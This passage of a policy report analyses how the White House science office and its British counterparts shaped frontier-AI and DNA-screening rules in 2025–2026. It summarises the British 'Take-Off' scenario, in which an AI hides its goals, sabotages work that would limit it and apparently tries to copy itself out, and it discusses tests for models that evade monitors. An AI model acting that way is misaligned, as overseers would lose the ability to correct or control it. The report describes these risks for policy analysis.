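Even then, a committee member employed in an industry may usually work on a rule for the whole industry, as long as the rule does not single out the member's employer. This exception does not cover shares in the employer, so Zuckerberg's Meta stock might bar him from such work even if his job there did not. The government can still grant a waiver if it decides that its need for the person's services outweighs the potential conflict. It gave Sacks waivers in 2025 for his interests in crypto and AI. That November, *The New York Times* counted 708 technology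 investments in his disclosures, at least 449 of them with ties to AI. His spokeswoman denied that he had a conflict.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act also calls for a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced" in its points of view, and for safeguards against undue influence by special interests. Judges have disagreed about whether courts can enforce the balance requirement, so a lawsuit over the committee's lack of biologists might fail before a court considered whether the membership was balanced.

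Disclosure is weak as well. Unpaid members generally report their finances to government ethics officials on a confidential form that the public can't see. Buntz therefore had to piece together the members' interests from rich lists, company results and stock market filings. The public can request a copy of a waiver, which at least shows that the government knew about the conflict and let the member take part anyway.

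## How advice becomes a presidential decision

No president has to follow science advice, or even ask for it. Three scholars have proposed explanations of when it still matters. The making of Executive Order 14409 in spring 2026 is a good test of these explanations because reporters followed it almost day by day. OSTP helped draft the order, but the Treasury secretary, the White House chief of staff and a few phone calls had far more influence on whether President Trump signed it. The order also gave its strongest powers to offices other than OSTP.

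### Three accounts of science advice

In the 1960s, Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist who served on PSAC, distinguished "policy for science" from "science in policy". The first is advice about science itself, such as how much to spend on physics, while the second uses science to help decide something else, such as whether to build a missile. His 1973 essay *Knowledge and Action* similarly separates organizing the search for knowledge from connecting that knowledge to policy.

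Brooks thought that PSAC's specialized knowledge was only part of its value for science in policy, and that its more important role may have been as a "transducer", turning what specialists knew into something policymakers could use. If he was right, OSTP should matter most when the president faces a technical problem that nobody else has explained. That may be rare, because the decision maker's own technical staff usually supplies plenty of information for major decisions, as Primack and von Hippel point out in *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors*, a chapter of their 1974 book.

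*The Rise and Fall of the Science Advisor to the President* (Pielke and Klein, 2009) draws on interviews with seven advisers who served presidents from Lyndon Johnson to George W. Bush. It concludes that the adviser had great influence only briefly, after Sputnik, and then became more of a "coordinator of budgets and programs". In Brooks's terms, the adviser kept policy for science but lost most of science in policy. One reason is that expertise spread through the government. About 350 scientists advised it in 1950, compared with roughly 8,000 on some 400 committees in 2003.

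Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and law at Harvard, asks who gets to decide what counts as science. In *The Fifth Branch*, a study of advisers to regulatory agencies, she argues that scientific claims are open to negotiation. In a later summary of the book, she writes that people create the boundary between science and policy as they give advice. Her paper on cancer-causing chemicals describes how the parties drew that boundary where it suited them. For example, a company that calls a safety limit a "policy" choice can argue that scientists should not set it.

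If she is right, offices around a president will compete to define the test for a danger, and the office that wins will have more power than one that only comments on the results.

Roger Pielke Jr., the political scientist who co-wrote the history of the post, is best known for his idea of the "honest broker", one of four roles for scientists described in his *Making sense of science in policy and politics*. A pure scientist stays out of decisions, a science arbiter answers factual questions, and an issue advocate argues for a preferred choice. An honest broker makes "an effort to expand (or at least clarify) the scope of choice" (quoted from his book in The New Atlantis' *Devaluing Science*) and leaves the choice to the decision maker. Pielke compares this to a travel website, which lists the available flights without telling anyone where to go.

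Pielke thinks that being an honest broker is very hard for one person, especially on a heated question, and that committees do it better. A science adviser whom the president picked to carry out a programme is therefore likely to become an advocate for it. *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, a critical review in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that so many people now advise the government that the individual scientist's voice "is lost in the din". Even an adviser who follows Pielke's advice perfectly could therefore have no effect.

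### From Mythos to the signing

In April 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, warned the heads of Wall Street banks about Anthropic's Mythos model (Fortune, 2026). Bessent was acting as the transducer, in Brooks's terms, by turning a technical finding about software into a warning about the financial system. Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, took the warning seriously.

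The Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office under Sean Cairncross, reportedly led much of the drafting of an executive order. At the end of April it began talks with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies, whose representatives had to sign non-disclosure agreements. In *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy*, by Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026), anonymous officials said that Bessent thought Cairncross was moving too slowly to protect banks and infrastructure, and that the two disagreed about whose job this was.

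TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026), which summarizes reporting by Politico, describes three camps. David Sacks, the former AI adviser, wanted a light touch. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his undersecretary Emil Michael wanted tighter restrictions on models like Mythos because they feared that China would obtain them. Wiles and Bessent took a middle position, favouring a voluntary scheme in which companies would show new models to the government first.

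Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, helped draft the order, although he is not in any of the three camps. Raw Story's *Trump's abrupt reversal on popular AI policy caught insiders off guard* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that also names Cairncross and the White House staff secretary, Will Scharf, among the drafters. They briefed Sacks in the week of the planned signing. Sacks said he could accept the order, although he wanted to shorten the period for which companies would have to share their models.

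Trump was due to sign the executive order on Thursday 21 May, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some invited executives were already flying to Washington. Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had each spoken to Trump since Wednesday night, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Sacks reportedly argued that a voluntary review could become compulsory and help China catch up. Trump told reporters he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger the American lead. Politico also reported another reason, that some chief executives could not attend and planned to send deputies.

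PCAST co-chair Kratsios had therefore helped draft the order that his fellow co-chair, Sacks, helped stop. The council itself played no reported part. The law that requires PCAST to deliberate in public does not cover a member's private call to the president, so Sacks did not have to publish his evidence or answer objections.

Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) argue in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that the main problem was that the White House had no reliable way to settle disagreements about frontier AI. They considered the order about as mild as a serious response could be. Politico's source said that the order skipped the interagency process, in which departments formally review a draft, but Fortune (2026) reported that several departments had negotiated over the wording for weeks. Both may be true if the departments bargained informally. Informal bargaining puts a small office like OSTP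 at a disadvantage because the office isn't guaranteed a chance to object.

WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross then revived the order. Executives at several of the largest AI companies had told officials that their models would keep getting more powerful, so the White House could not put off a decision forever. Aides worked through the weekend. On Monday 1 June, Wiles and Bessent attended a high-level meeting, with Sacks on the phone. Trump approved the order that night and signed it the next day.

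The signed order differs little from the May draft, which Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces in full. The main difference is that the draft let the government have a model for up to 90 days before other trusted partners received it, while the signed order allows up to 30. The wording on the science adviser's role is identical.

The reported arguments about the 90 days concerned the burden on companies and the race with China, although how long testers need to find a model's most dangerous abilities is partly a technical question. WIRED's sources said Trump settled on 30 days because he felt that enough of the industry accepted it. An honest broker could have told him what the NSA was likely to find and miss in 30, 60 or 90 days. Trump might still have chosen 30, but he would have known what he was giving up. Kratsios may have told him this in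 private, though none of the accounts mentions it.

### Which office got which power

Trump followed the order on 5 June with a memorandum on national security, NSPM-11, which covers the AI that the armed forces and intelligence agencies use themselves. It replaced President Biden's memorandum of 2024. Together the two documents divide the work as follows:

| Office | Order 14409 | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
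| Treasury | Leads the clearinghouse for software flaws; jointly designs the cyber benchmark and the voluntary framework | Helps coordinate a risk strategy for the security agencies |
| NSA | Jointly designs the benchmark and framework; its director decides which models they cover | Jointly writes the risk strategy and the test methods |
| CISA | Issues binding cyber directives to civilian agencies; jointly designs the benchmark and framework | No separate role |
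| National Cyber Director | Advises on almost every part | Reviews the risk strategy and test methods before publication |
| NIST | Advises on the benchmark and framework | No role |
| Science adviser | Advises on the benchmark, the framework and which models they cover | Co-leads a plan for computing power; reviews the risk strategy and test methods before publication |

The science adviser leads nothing in Order 14409, and the text in the Federal Register mentions him only in the section on frontier models.

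As Jasanoff predicted, the offices fought over who should define the test. National security officials argued that intelligence agencies, rather than civilian standards bodies, should evaluate models with Mythos's hacking skills, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. OpenAI and others argued for a civilian agency. The NSA won, which gave it the power to decide what level of hacking ability makes a model dangerous enough to be covered.

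A simpler explanation is that the NSA employs expert hackers and OSTP does not. Expertise explains the Treasury's role less well. A technology industry source told Axios that it was unclear "what is their substantive expertise in this area". *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, connects the Treasury's role to the importance of protecting banks and to Bessent's own activity. The Treasury probably has a share in the benchmark because of Bessent's initiative, while expertise probably explains who runs it.

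NSPM-11 gives the science adviser more to do. He and the budget director had 90 days to write a plan to give every national security agency enough computing power. The plan should include highly secure computing centres and a "test range" for AI, if money is available. This is the only task in either document that the science adviser leads, even jointly, and it closely fits Pielke and Klein's description of the job.

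The memorandum also requires security agencies to tell the science adviser when they make an exception to its rule on contracts. Under that rule, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, for example by keeping the ability to switch off a system that soldiers depend on. An exception can last up to a year, and the agency's head must report it in writing to the science adviser and the national security adviser within 30 days. The science adviser also sees the security agencies' methods for testing AI before those methods are published.

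That second power could matter for loss of control. The White House memorandum defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, so Kratsios could ask whether the proposed tests would detect a model that hides its actions from its monitors. But the memorandum does not explain what happens if he objects, and it does not let him block a method he considers weak.

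### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The accord of 29 September continued the same kind of division. It leaves outside auditors to check companies' controls, and its known terms give OSTP no part in those checks.

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its other leaders are Michael from the Pentagon, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chairman Andrew Ferguson, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Ruberry lists the vice president, the defense secretary, the Treasury secretary and Sacks as further members. Kratsios is not on that list, though it may be incomplete.

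The task force divided its work at its first formal meeting on 15 October. According to Stan, Clayton and Cairncross run a working group on the accord, and Michael handles incident reporting. PCAST was given a study of AI risk, the part of the work that most resembles traditional science advice. Kratsios can therefore take part in the task force's work through PCAST, which he co-chairs with Sacks.

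For the science office, the main advantage of this arrangement is that the people who hear its advice can act on it. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, and the Pentagon is a major customer for AI. The FTC can sue companies for deceiving the public, which might give the accord some legal force if a company publicly promised an audit and then skipped it.

The disadvantage is that these officials' other jobs affect what they look for. An intelligence chief is likely to look first for espionage and theft. Michael was arguing for tighter restrictions on Mythos-type models before he took charge of incident reports, which makes him an advocate in Pielke's terms. Anthropic, which his department had blacklisted, may also hesitate to send the Pentagon a frank account of how its model misbehaved.

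OSTP could in principle look at such reports with less at stake, since it neither buys AI for the military nor prosecutes anyone. But Kratsios promotes the American AI industry, so he isn't neutral either.

### Displaced, or working out of sight?

Other offices may have pushed OSTP aside in 2026, when AI became a security problem. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (18 June 2026) supports this reading. It names the people running AI policy as Bessent, Wiles, Cairncross, Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had just imposed export controls on Anthropic. Kratsios is not on the list. When Amazon had concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models, it took them to Bessent.

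Sriram Krishnan, who had helped write the AI Action Plan, was also about to leave. According to Axios, Baasch, an economic adviser, was carrying on Krishnan's and Sacks's work inside the White House.

OSTP may instead work by coordination, which leaves little public record. It might draft a paragraph or settle a dispute between two departments, and someone else would announce the result. A former OSTP official told Statecraft, a newsletter of policy interviews, that power in this White House often went to whoever seemed to know the subject and could be useful quickly. He said the chief of staff looked about ten days ahead. Executive orders rarely record that kind of help. Kratsios's part in the May draft became public only because the signing fell through and reporters asked what had happened.

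The best evidence for this reading is OSTP's leading role in the 2025 Action Plan, because other bodies then carried out its proposals. For example, when the Commerce Department's testing centre signed new agreements with developers in May 2026, the centre got most of the attention, so someone who looked only at 2026 could easily miss OSTP's contribution.

But the Action Plan is also evidence that OSTP's leadership is visible when it happens. Trump assigned the task in a public order, and accounts of the plan credited Kratsios and Krishnan by name. If OSTP had led the response to Mythos, some of the many officials who talked to reporters that spring would probably have mentioned it. Instead they described a contest between Bessent, Cairncross and Sacks. Writing the plan also suited a small office that depends on other agencies for expertise, because the subject was broad, there was no emergency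 and the work could take six months. Mythos required a quick decision about access to particular models.

Displacement therefore explains more of the evidence on frontier models, but the word suggests that OSTP once controlled these decisions, and Pielke and Klein's history gives little reason to think that science advisers normally do. OSTP was also not the only White House policy office to be sidelined. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, argued that the National Cyber Director's office did not seem to be using its expertise to coordinate the response, although cybersecurity is its whole purpose. The officials who gained the most influence ran a department or had easy access to Trump.

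The coordination reading fits computing power and research better, where the science adviser still formally leads. It could also prove right about other areas. A draft of the order with Kratsios's comments would show what he changed, but the law lets a president keep confidential advice closed for up to 12 years after leaving office. Kratsios's review of the security agencies' test methods may provide evidence sooner. If the NSA published a method and said it had added a test for models that evade monitoring because the science adviser asked for one, that would be good evidence that he had influence without a leading role.

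## Rules OSTP has written itself: screening orders for synthetic DNA

The science adviser is only consulted about which frontier models the government should test, but OSTP has written its own requirements for a related danger, the sale of synthetic DNA. A scientist sends a company a genetic sequence as text, and the company builds the molecule and ships it. OSTP had no power over these companies, so in April 2024 it published rules requiring scientists with federal research money to buy only from companies that check what they are selling and to whom.

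### Why sellers check orders

In 2002 researchers in New York State reported that they had built poliovirus from mail-order DNA. Synthetic nucleic acids (DNA and its chemical relative RNA) go into new medicines and everyday experiments, and almost all orders are harmless. To find the exceptions, a careful seller uses software to compare each order with "sequences of concern", which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If the software finds a match, staff check the customer, because a vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to want part of a dangerous virus.

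ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from the health department's preparedness office, describes similar guidance. Sellers should verify every recipient of a sequence of concern, and everyone in the supply chain should keep records. The guidance also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's laboratory.

Screening was voluntary for a long time. The government issued its first guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), and the industry based its own standards on the 2010 version. Companies that ignored those standards saved the cost of screening software and staff.

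AI made screening DNA orders more urgent in two ways. First, more people might try to make a pathogen with a chatbot's help, but they would still need the biological material. Screening their orders can stop them whichever model they used, including an open model that its developer can no longer withdraw. Second, specialised AI tools can design new proteins, and screening software built to recognise known threats may miss unfamiliar ones.

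### How a grant condition reaches a company

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 gave OSTP 180 days to write a screening framework. OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) came out on 29 April 2024, the first working day after the deadline. It was meant to work like this:

1. OSTP describes what a responsible seller does.
2. Within another 180 days, each agency that pays for life-science research makes it a condition of funding that recipients buy only from sellers who follow the framework.
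3. A seller who wants those customers signs a statement that it complies, and either posts it online or gives it to the buyer.
4. The scientist checks for the statement before ordering, because buying elsewhere would break the terms of the grant.

The framework was therefore a recommendation for sellers, as OSTP's own announcement put it, but a requirement for scientists with federal grants. Sellers' duties included screening customers and sequences, reporting suspicious orders to the FBI, keeping records and protecting their data, according to a summary on a discussion forum, *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*.

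Funding conditions suit a small office because they require no new law or inspectors. The government funds a great deal of research, and a seller that serves both public and private laboratories may find it simpler to screen every customer. OSTP said it expected other funders to adopt the requirements.

But the condition applies only to purchases made with federal money. A company using its own funds, a privately funded laboratory or a hobbyist could still buy from a seller that checked nothing, and a seller with only private customers had little reason to change. The framework also relied on sellers to vouch for themselves. omb.report, a site that collects federal paperwork, has the official text behind the attestation form, in which a seller "indicates" that it adheres to the framework. A signature shows that someone at the company accepted responsibility, but a seller with poor screening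 software could sign in good faith.

In September 2024 OSTP gave researchers a grace period until April 2025. President Trump revoked Order 14110 in January 2025, but the framework remained in place. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US* said that from 26 April 2025 sellers had to take six actions before they could serve federally funded customers. On 5 May, nine days after that requirement began, Trump ordered a replacement for the framework.

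### Eighteen months without a settled rule

Executive Order 14292 of 5 May 2025, on the safety of biological research, required OSTP to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The new president wanted tougher screening, not a repeal like the one in January. The order also called for legislative proposals within 180 days. In *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework*, a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Weathers (2025) welcomed the order and argued that only Congress could extend the rules to buyers without federal funds.

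The AI Action Plan followed in July 2025, less than two weeks before the deadline. It repeated that federally funded institutions should use sellers who screen, and added that the government should enforce this instead of relying on sellers' own statements. It also asked OSTP to bring government and industry together to develop a way for sellers to share information about suspicious customers. Without such sharing, a person turned away by one company could try another.

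The deadline passed on 3 August 2025 with no new framework. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* carried a notice that agencies would revise or replace the document, so a university purchasing office was told that the rule would change but not when. No public account explains the delay. In August 2026 The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* reported that the administration was reviving biosecurity work it had cut, amid growing fears that AI could enable a biological attack.

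The White House issued its National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security think tank, and *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, from CITI Program, a research-training provider, describe its terms. Both attribute the policy to the White House without naming OSTP. OSTP very probably wrote it or led the work, because the May 2025 order had given the office that job (EBRC, *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292*, 2025).

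| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that a seller complies | The seller's own signed statement | NIST verifies the screening service; the health department publishes a list of approved sellers |
| Benchtop machines | Makers should build in screening | The machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use |
| Suspicious orders | Sellers report them | Screening services also report them directly to the authorities |
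| Penalties | None comparable | Immediate loss of funding, and up to five years without any more |
| Privately funded buyers | Not covered | Not covered |

A single researcher's violation can bring penalties on the whole institution, so a university may well block purchases from unapproved sellers in its ordering system instead of relying on each laboratory to remember the rule. The policy also links compliance to the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government.

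None of this was fully in force in December 2026. The duties take effect in stages over 340 days, ending in October 2027, and much depends on NIST, which must write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences, and test both screeners and sellers by trying to trick them. The policy makes NIST's work "subject to the availability of funding", and if NIST cannot do the testing, the policy loses its main advantage over the old one. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a news story in *Science*, reports that Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but said that NIST had a great deal to do in a short time and might not get the money.

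Other specialists in the same account had wider doubts. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought the policy would make misuse harder, but regretted that it covered only federally funded researchers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy applies only to new machines and only in the United States. She would spend more on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which also help against natural outbreaks.

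### The buyers only Congress can reach

The 2026 policy encourages screening of all orders, but NTI found no mechanism for achieving this. Two bipartisan bills, one in each chamber of Congress, would extend screening to the whole market, but neither had become law when NTI wrote on 12 November.

Support for such a law is unusually broad. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents an open letter, published in June, whose signatories include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. Leaders of American DNA companies signed it too, and GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) also lists former White House officials. The DNA companies' support is more telling than the AI companies', because they, not the AI companies, would have to carry out the checks. But they also have a commercial motive, since a law would force their less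 careful rivals to bear the same costs. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* makes this case openly, arguing that companies that refuse to meet the standard would lose access to the world's largest market.

Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, also sees industry support as a source of momentum but warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules for its own benefit. For example, established sellers might accept costly certification because start-ups could not afford it.

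A screening rule's effectiveness depends on how well the screening works as well as how many buyers the rule covers. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), written for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, proposes 2030 targets for both. More than 80% of companies should screen orders and customers, and 90% should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. DNA should also remain cheap and easy for legitimate customers to buy. An outsider could check whether all of these targets are met, which is not true of most goals in AI policy.

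### The same lever on pathogen research

OSTP had used research funding to limit biological danger before. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the White House announced a pause in new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to spread. It asked scientists already doing such work to stop voluntarily. The pause took effect quickly because the government only had to withhold its own money and didn't need sellers to cooperate.

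The pause lasted more than three years. In January 2017, eleven days before President Obama left office, OSTP published guidance on how departments should review such experiments before paying for them. This was only a recommendation, and it had no practical effect until that December, when the health department adopted a review process based on it and lifted the pause. Trump was president by then, so OSTP's advice had survived a change of party. Critics later complained that the process covered too little, and it reviewed only a handful of projects in its first years.

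OSTP wrote a broader policy in 2024, which was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, Trump's order on biological research directed OSTP to replace that policy too. The replacement appeared in July 2026. It ends federal support for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, meaning work that gives a pathogen new harmful abilities, according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, published by CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

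Unlike the 2017 policy, this one bars funding for seven kinds of experiment instead of sending them for closer review, and it appears to apply to all pathogens, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese feature on the dispute. A new government board takes over reviews that the funding agencies used to do.

SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reported that even some scientists who wanted tighter rules feared the vague wording would cause confusion. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, told reporters that the policy could be too loose or too strict in practice. All 40 projects that the government had halted in 2025 were to stay halted. About half of them concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

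Rules for DNA screening are easier to write than rules for experiments that alter microbes. A seller compares an order with a list, whereas a scientist planning an experiment has to predict what the altered microbe will do. Rules on frontier AI would involve the same difficulty of prediction, because developers often cannot tell what a model will be able to do until they have trained it.

### A test that led to repairs

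*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science* in October 2025, tested Order 14110's assumption that AI would strain the screening system. A team led by Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft used AI tools to design altered versions of harmful proteins, on a computer only, and ran the designs through screening software. Some products missed many of them. The team told the software's makers and the US government before publishing. The makers issued fixes that greatly improved detection, though some designs still got through.

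Cybersecurity researchers handle software flaws in much the same way, warning the vendor before they publish. The journal also let the authors keep the sensitive data with an outside body that decides who may see it, so other scientists could read the finding and ask for the details. This arrangement fell between full publication and the silence of the Commerce Department's AI testing centre.

A follow-up tested four repaired products on a harder version of the task. Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, reports that two already performed better than the US framework called for and that upgrades improved the other two. He still considers it urgent to develop different approaches because the design tools keep improving. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes one candidate, Google DeepMind's proof-of-concept watermark for AI-designed proteins.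 The watermark could help only with designs from tools that apply it.

Horvitz had been a member of Biden's PCAST, but the researchers did not go through the council or wait for a federal rule to get the 2025 repairs made. They knew who could fix the problem and contacted those people directly.

### How far OSTP's influence went

OSTP had reasonable evidence for its screening rules in 2024, because sellers of synthetic DNA had been screening orders for over a decade and the office could see what was practical. Its evidence on AI was thinner, because the Microsoft results were still unpublished and nobody had used AI to carry out a biological attack. NIST's tests could give the government evidence of its own.

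The framework was also far more specific than most of what OSTP and PCAST have produced on AI. It set out what sellers should do, which buyers had to require it of them, and when that requirement would start.

Biden ordered agencies to put the framework into their funding terms before OSTP wrote it, so it is not clear that they acted because of OSTP. The president decided that there would be a rule and left OSTP to decide much of its content, such as what a seller must attest to and which sequences count.

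The text of the 2024 framework did not last, but its screening requirement survived a change of party and a president who cancelled the executive order it came from, and it returned in a stricter form. These changes caused delay, and grantees will not face the full requirements until October 2027, three and a half years after OSTP first published them. A future president can revise them again unless Congress passes a law.

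## Chief scientific advisers and science panels outside the United States

Like the OSTP director, science advisers in other countries cannot demand evidence on frontier AI from the companies that hold most of it. In response, Britain built a government testing institute, which companies work with voluntarily. The European Union passed a law under which 60 outside scientists can send the regulator a formal alert about a dangerous model and ask it to obtain a company's documents. Neither arrangement puts the chief scientific advisers in charge of testing.

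### Britain's science office and its scenarios

Britain's Government Chief Scientific Adviser is a civil servant who advises the prime minister and cabinet. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak appointed the current adviser, the mathematical biologist Angela McLean, in 2023. She leads the Government Office for Science, which studies long-term questions for the whole government but has no laboratory for testing AI. No statute protects her post or gives her a right to publish.

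The UK's Government Office for Science began work on frontier AI in April 2023, the month the chief scientific adviser who heads it took up her post. It consulted more than 50 experts for its paper, *Future Risks of Frontier AI*, which looked ahead to 2030. The government released this and two other papers that October, a week before it hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. One of the other papers drew on intelligence assessments of how AI would help criminals and hostile states, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*.

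City A.M.'s *No10* highlighted the paper's conclusion that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future models. The office's experts still thought such a threat "highly unlikely", because an AI system would have to outpace efforts to contain it and avoid being switched off. The US committee of 2016 had also lacked evidence, but it concluded that fears about superintelligence should have little effect on policy. The British paper left the question open, but saying that a threat cannot be ruled out gives a minister little idea of how likely it is or how much to spend on preventing it.

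The scenarios were the more practical part. To build them, the office chose five uncertain factors, such as how capable AI would become and how well countries would cooperate, and gave each two extreme outcomes. That makes 32 possible combinations. Staff discarded those that made no sense, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative.

In its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, the office says it drafted the scenarios quickly for the summit, may have missed some evidence and "deliberately avoided" largely benign futures. Readers who took the five scenarios as a fair sample of possible futures would therefore have been too pessimistic. The full report came out only in April 2025, according to the UK government's update log (2023), so for 18 months outsiders could not examine all the reasoning behind the summaries.

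The Government Office for Science published a new set of scenarios, *AI Scenarios 2030*, on 15 June 2026. It wrote them with the science department and the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body. The new set adds a more hopeful scenario, Augmented Growth, for balance.

| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | What happens to safety |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperforms people at a minority of mental tasks | Defences generally keep pace with attackers |
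| Open Frontier | Much the same | Freely downloadable models nearly catch up with closed ones, and misuse spreads |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most mental tasks | Allies agree on safety standards, but compliance is hard to confirm |
| Transformation Economy | Much the same | AI mostly does what its operators want, but displaces many workers |
| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at almost all mental tasks | The leading system hides its goals and resists control |

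Take-Off describes loss of control in more detail than any OSTP publication on AI. In this scenario, the leading system picks up unwanted goals during training without its developers noticing. It quietly sabotages work that might limit its freedom. A leaked memo suggests it tried to copy itself to an outside server, but the incidents look isolated and the repairs seem to work. Officials also fear falling behind China, so they dismiss the warnings and give the system control of critical infrastructure.

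The office's conclusion is firmer than in 2023. It now finds that AI could cause "serious, potentially even existential harms, without government intervention". Part of the reason is how quickly models have improved. Citing the evaluator METR, the office notes that the length of software task the best models finish about half the time rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. The length doubled about every three months. The office cautions that programming tasks are tidier than most work, so the figure does not show that AI can handle 12 hours of any job.

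Some of the evidence still comes from AI companies. The office cites an Anthropic press release for its statement that AI crossed critical risk thresholds in 2025, although one of its partners on the report tests frontier models for the government. The press release may have been easier to quote than confidential results, but readers cannot tell whether the government had confirmed Anthropic's assessment.

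The office marks the scenarios as "not a statement of policy", does not estimate how likely each one is and leaves out anything the British government might do in response. These choices make the scenarios useful for testing a plan. The health department, for example, can ask whether its plan for AI in hospitals would still work in the Open Frontier scenario. But the scenarios have limits as advice. They recommend no particular action, so an outsider cannot later check whether ministers followed the advice.

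### How British test results travel

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. By the end of 2025, it had tested more than 30 advanced models. It relies on companies to grant access voluntarily, as CAISI does in Washington, but it has several times as much money and publishes more of its findings.

The institute published detailed tests of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model within six days, and the government then wrote to business leaders, according to an analysis summarised in The EU AI Act Newsletter. A British company that received the letter could read the test results and judge for itself how worried to be, whereas the best-known American warnings about Mythos were private.

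McLean can read what the institute publishes, and her staff worked with its researchers on the 2026 scenarios. No published rule requires the institute to send her confidential results, so she relies on cooperation between officials. Her position is hardly better than Kratsios's in this respect, except that the cooperation has produced a public document with both bodies' names on it.

The two bodies may have become more separate since. On 24 July 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham's government announced that the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet would take over responsibility for the institute, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. The same office houses an AI Taskforce under Patrick Vallance, who was chief scientific adviser before McLean and now reports directly to Burnham. The government closed the science department, which had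 housed the institute, and divided its work between two other departments and the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*.

Vallance has the scientific training, long record in government and direct access to the prime minister that science advisers usually want, but his main task is to use AI for economic growth and better public services. If a test showed that a popular model was unsafe, he would have to weigh the result against a programme he is supposed to deliver, a conflict similar to the one Kratsios has.

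The testers can also report directly to the prime minister. On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026) addressed a letter to Burnham, and No 10 published it the next day. This is much more open than CAISSI's informal reporting to the White House. A direct letter also gives fewer officials the chance to soften the findings. But because No 10 published the letter, it is unclear whether the institute could have done so without No 10's consent.

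Leaving out the chief scientific adviser makes it harder to assess the practical consequences of what a model can do. A tester can show that a model finds flaws in hospital software, but McLean's office is better placed to find out how many hospitals use the software and how long repairs would take.

### The joint letter of March 2024

The British counterpart to PCAST is the Council for Science and Technology, whose outside members advise the prime minister. McLean co-chairs it, much as the American science adviser co-chairs PCAST. The two councils met in public in Washington on 14 March 2024 and then sent a joint letter to President Biden and Prime Minister Sunak.

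The meeting was partly a diplomatic commitment. The two governments had called for closer work between the councils in June 2021, and Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, mentioned this when she opened the session, according to the summary by the Council for Science and Technology (2024). The White House's *PCAST and UK Prime Minister’s Council for Science and Technology Meet* (2024) describes a broad discussion of how science can help countries prepare for "known and unforeseen risks", and of possible cooperation on AI. The letter, published as the Council for Science and Technology's *Joint statement to leaders*, lists technological change alongside climate change, biodiversity loss, ageing populations and the lessons of COVID-19.

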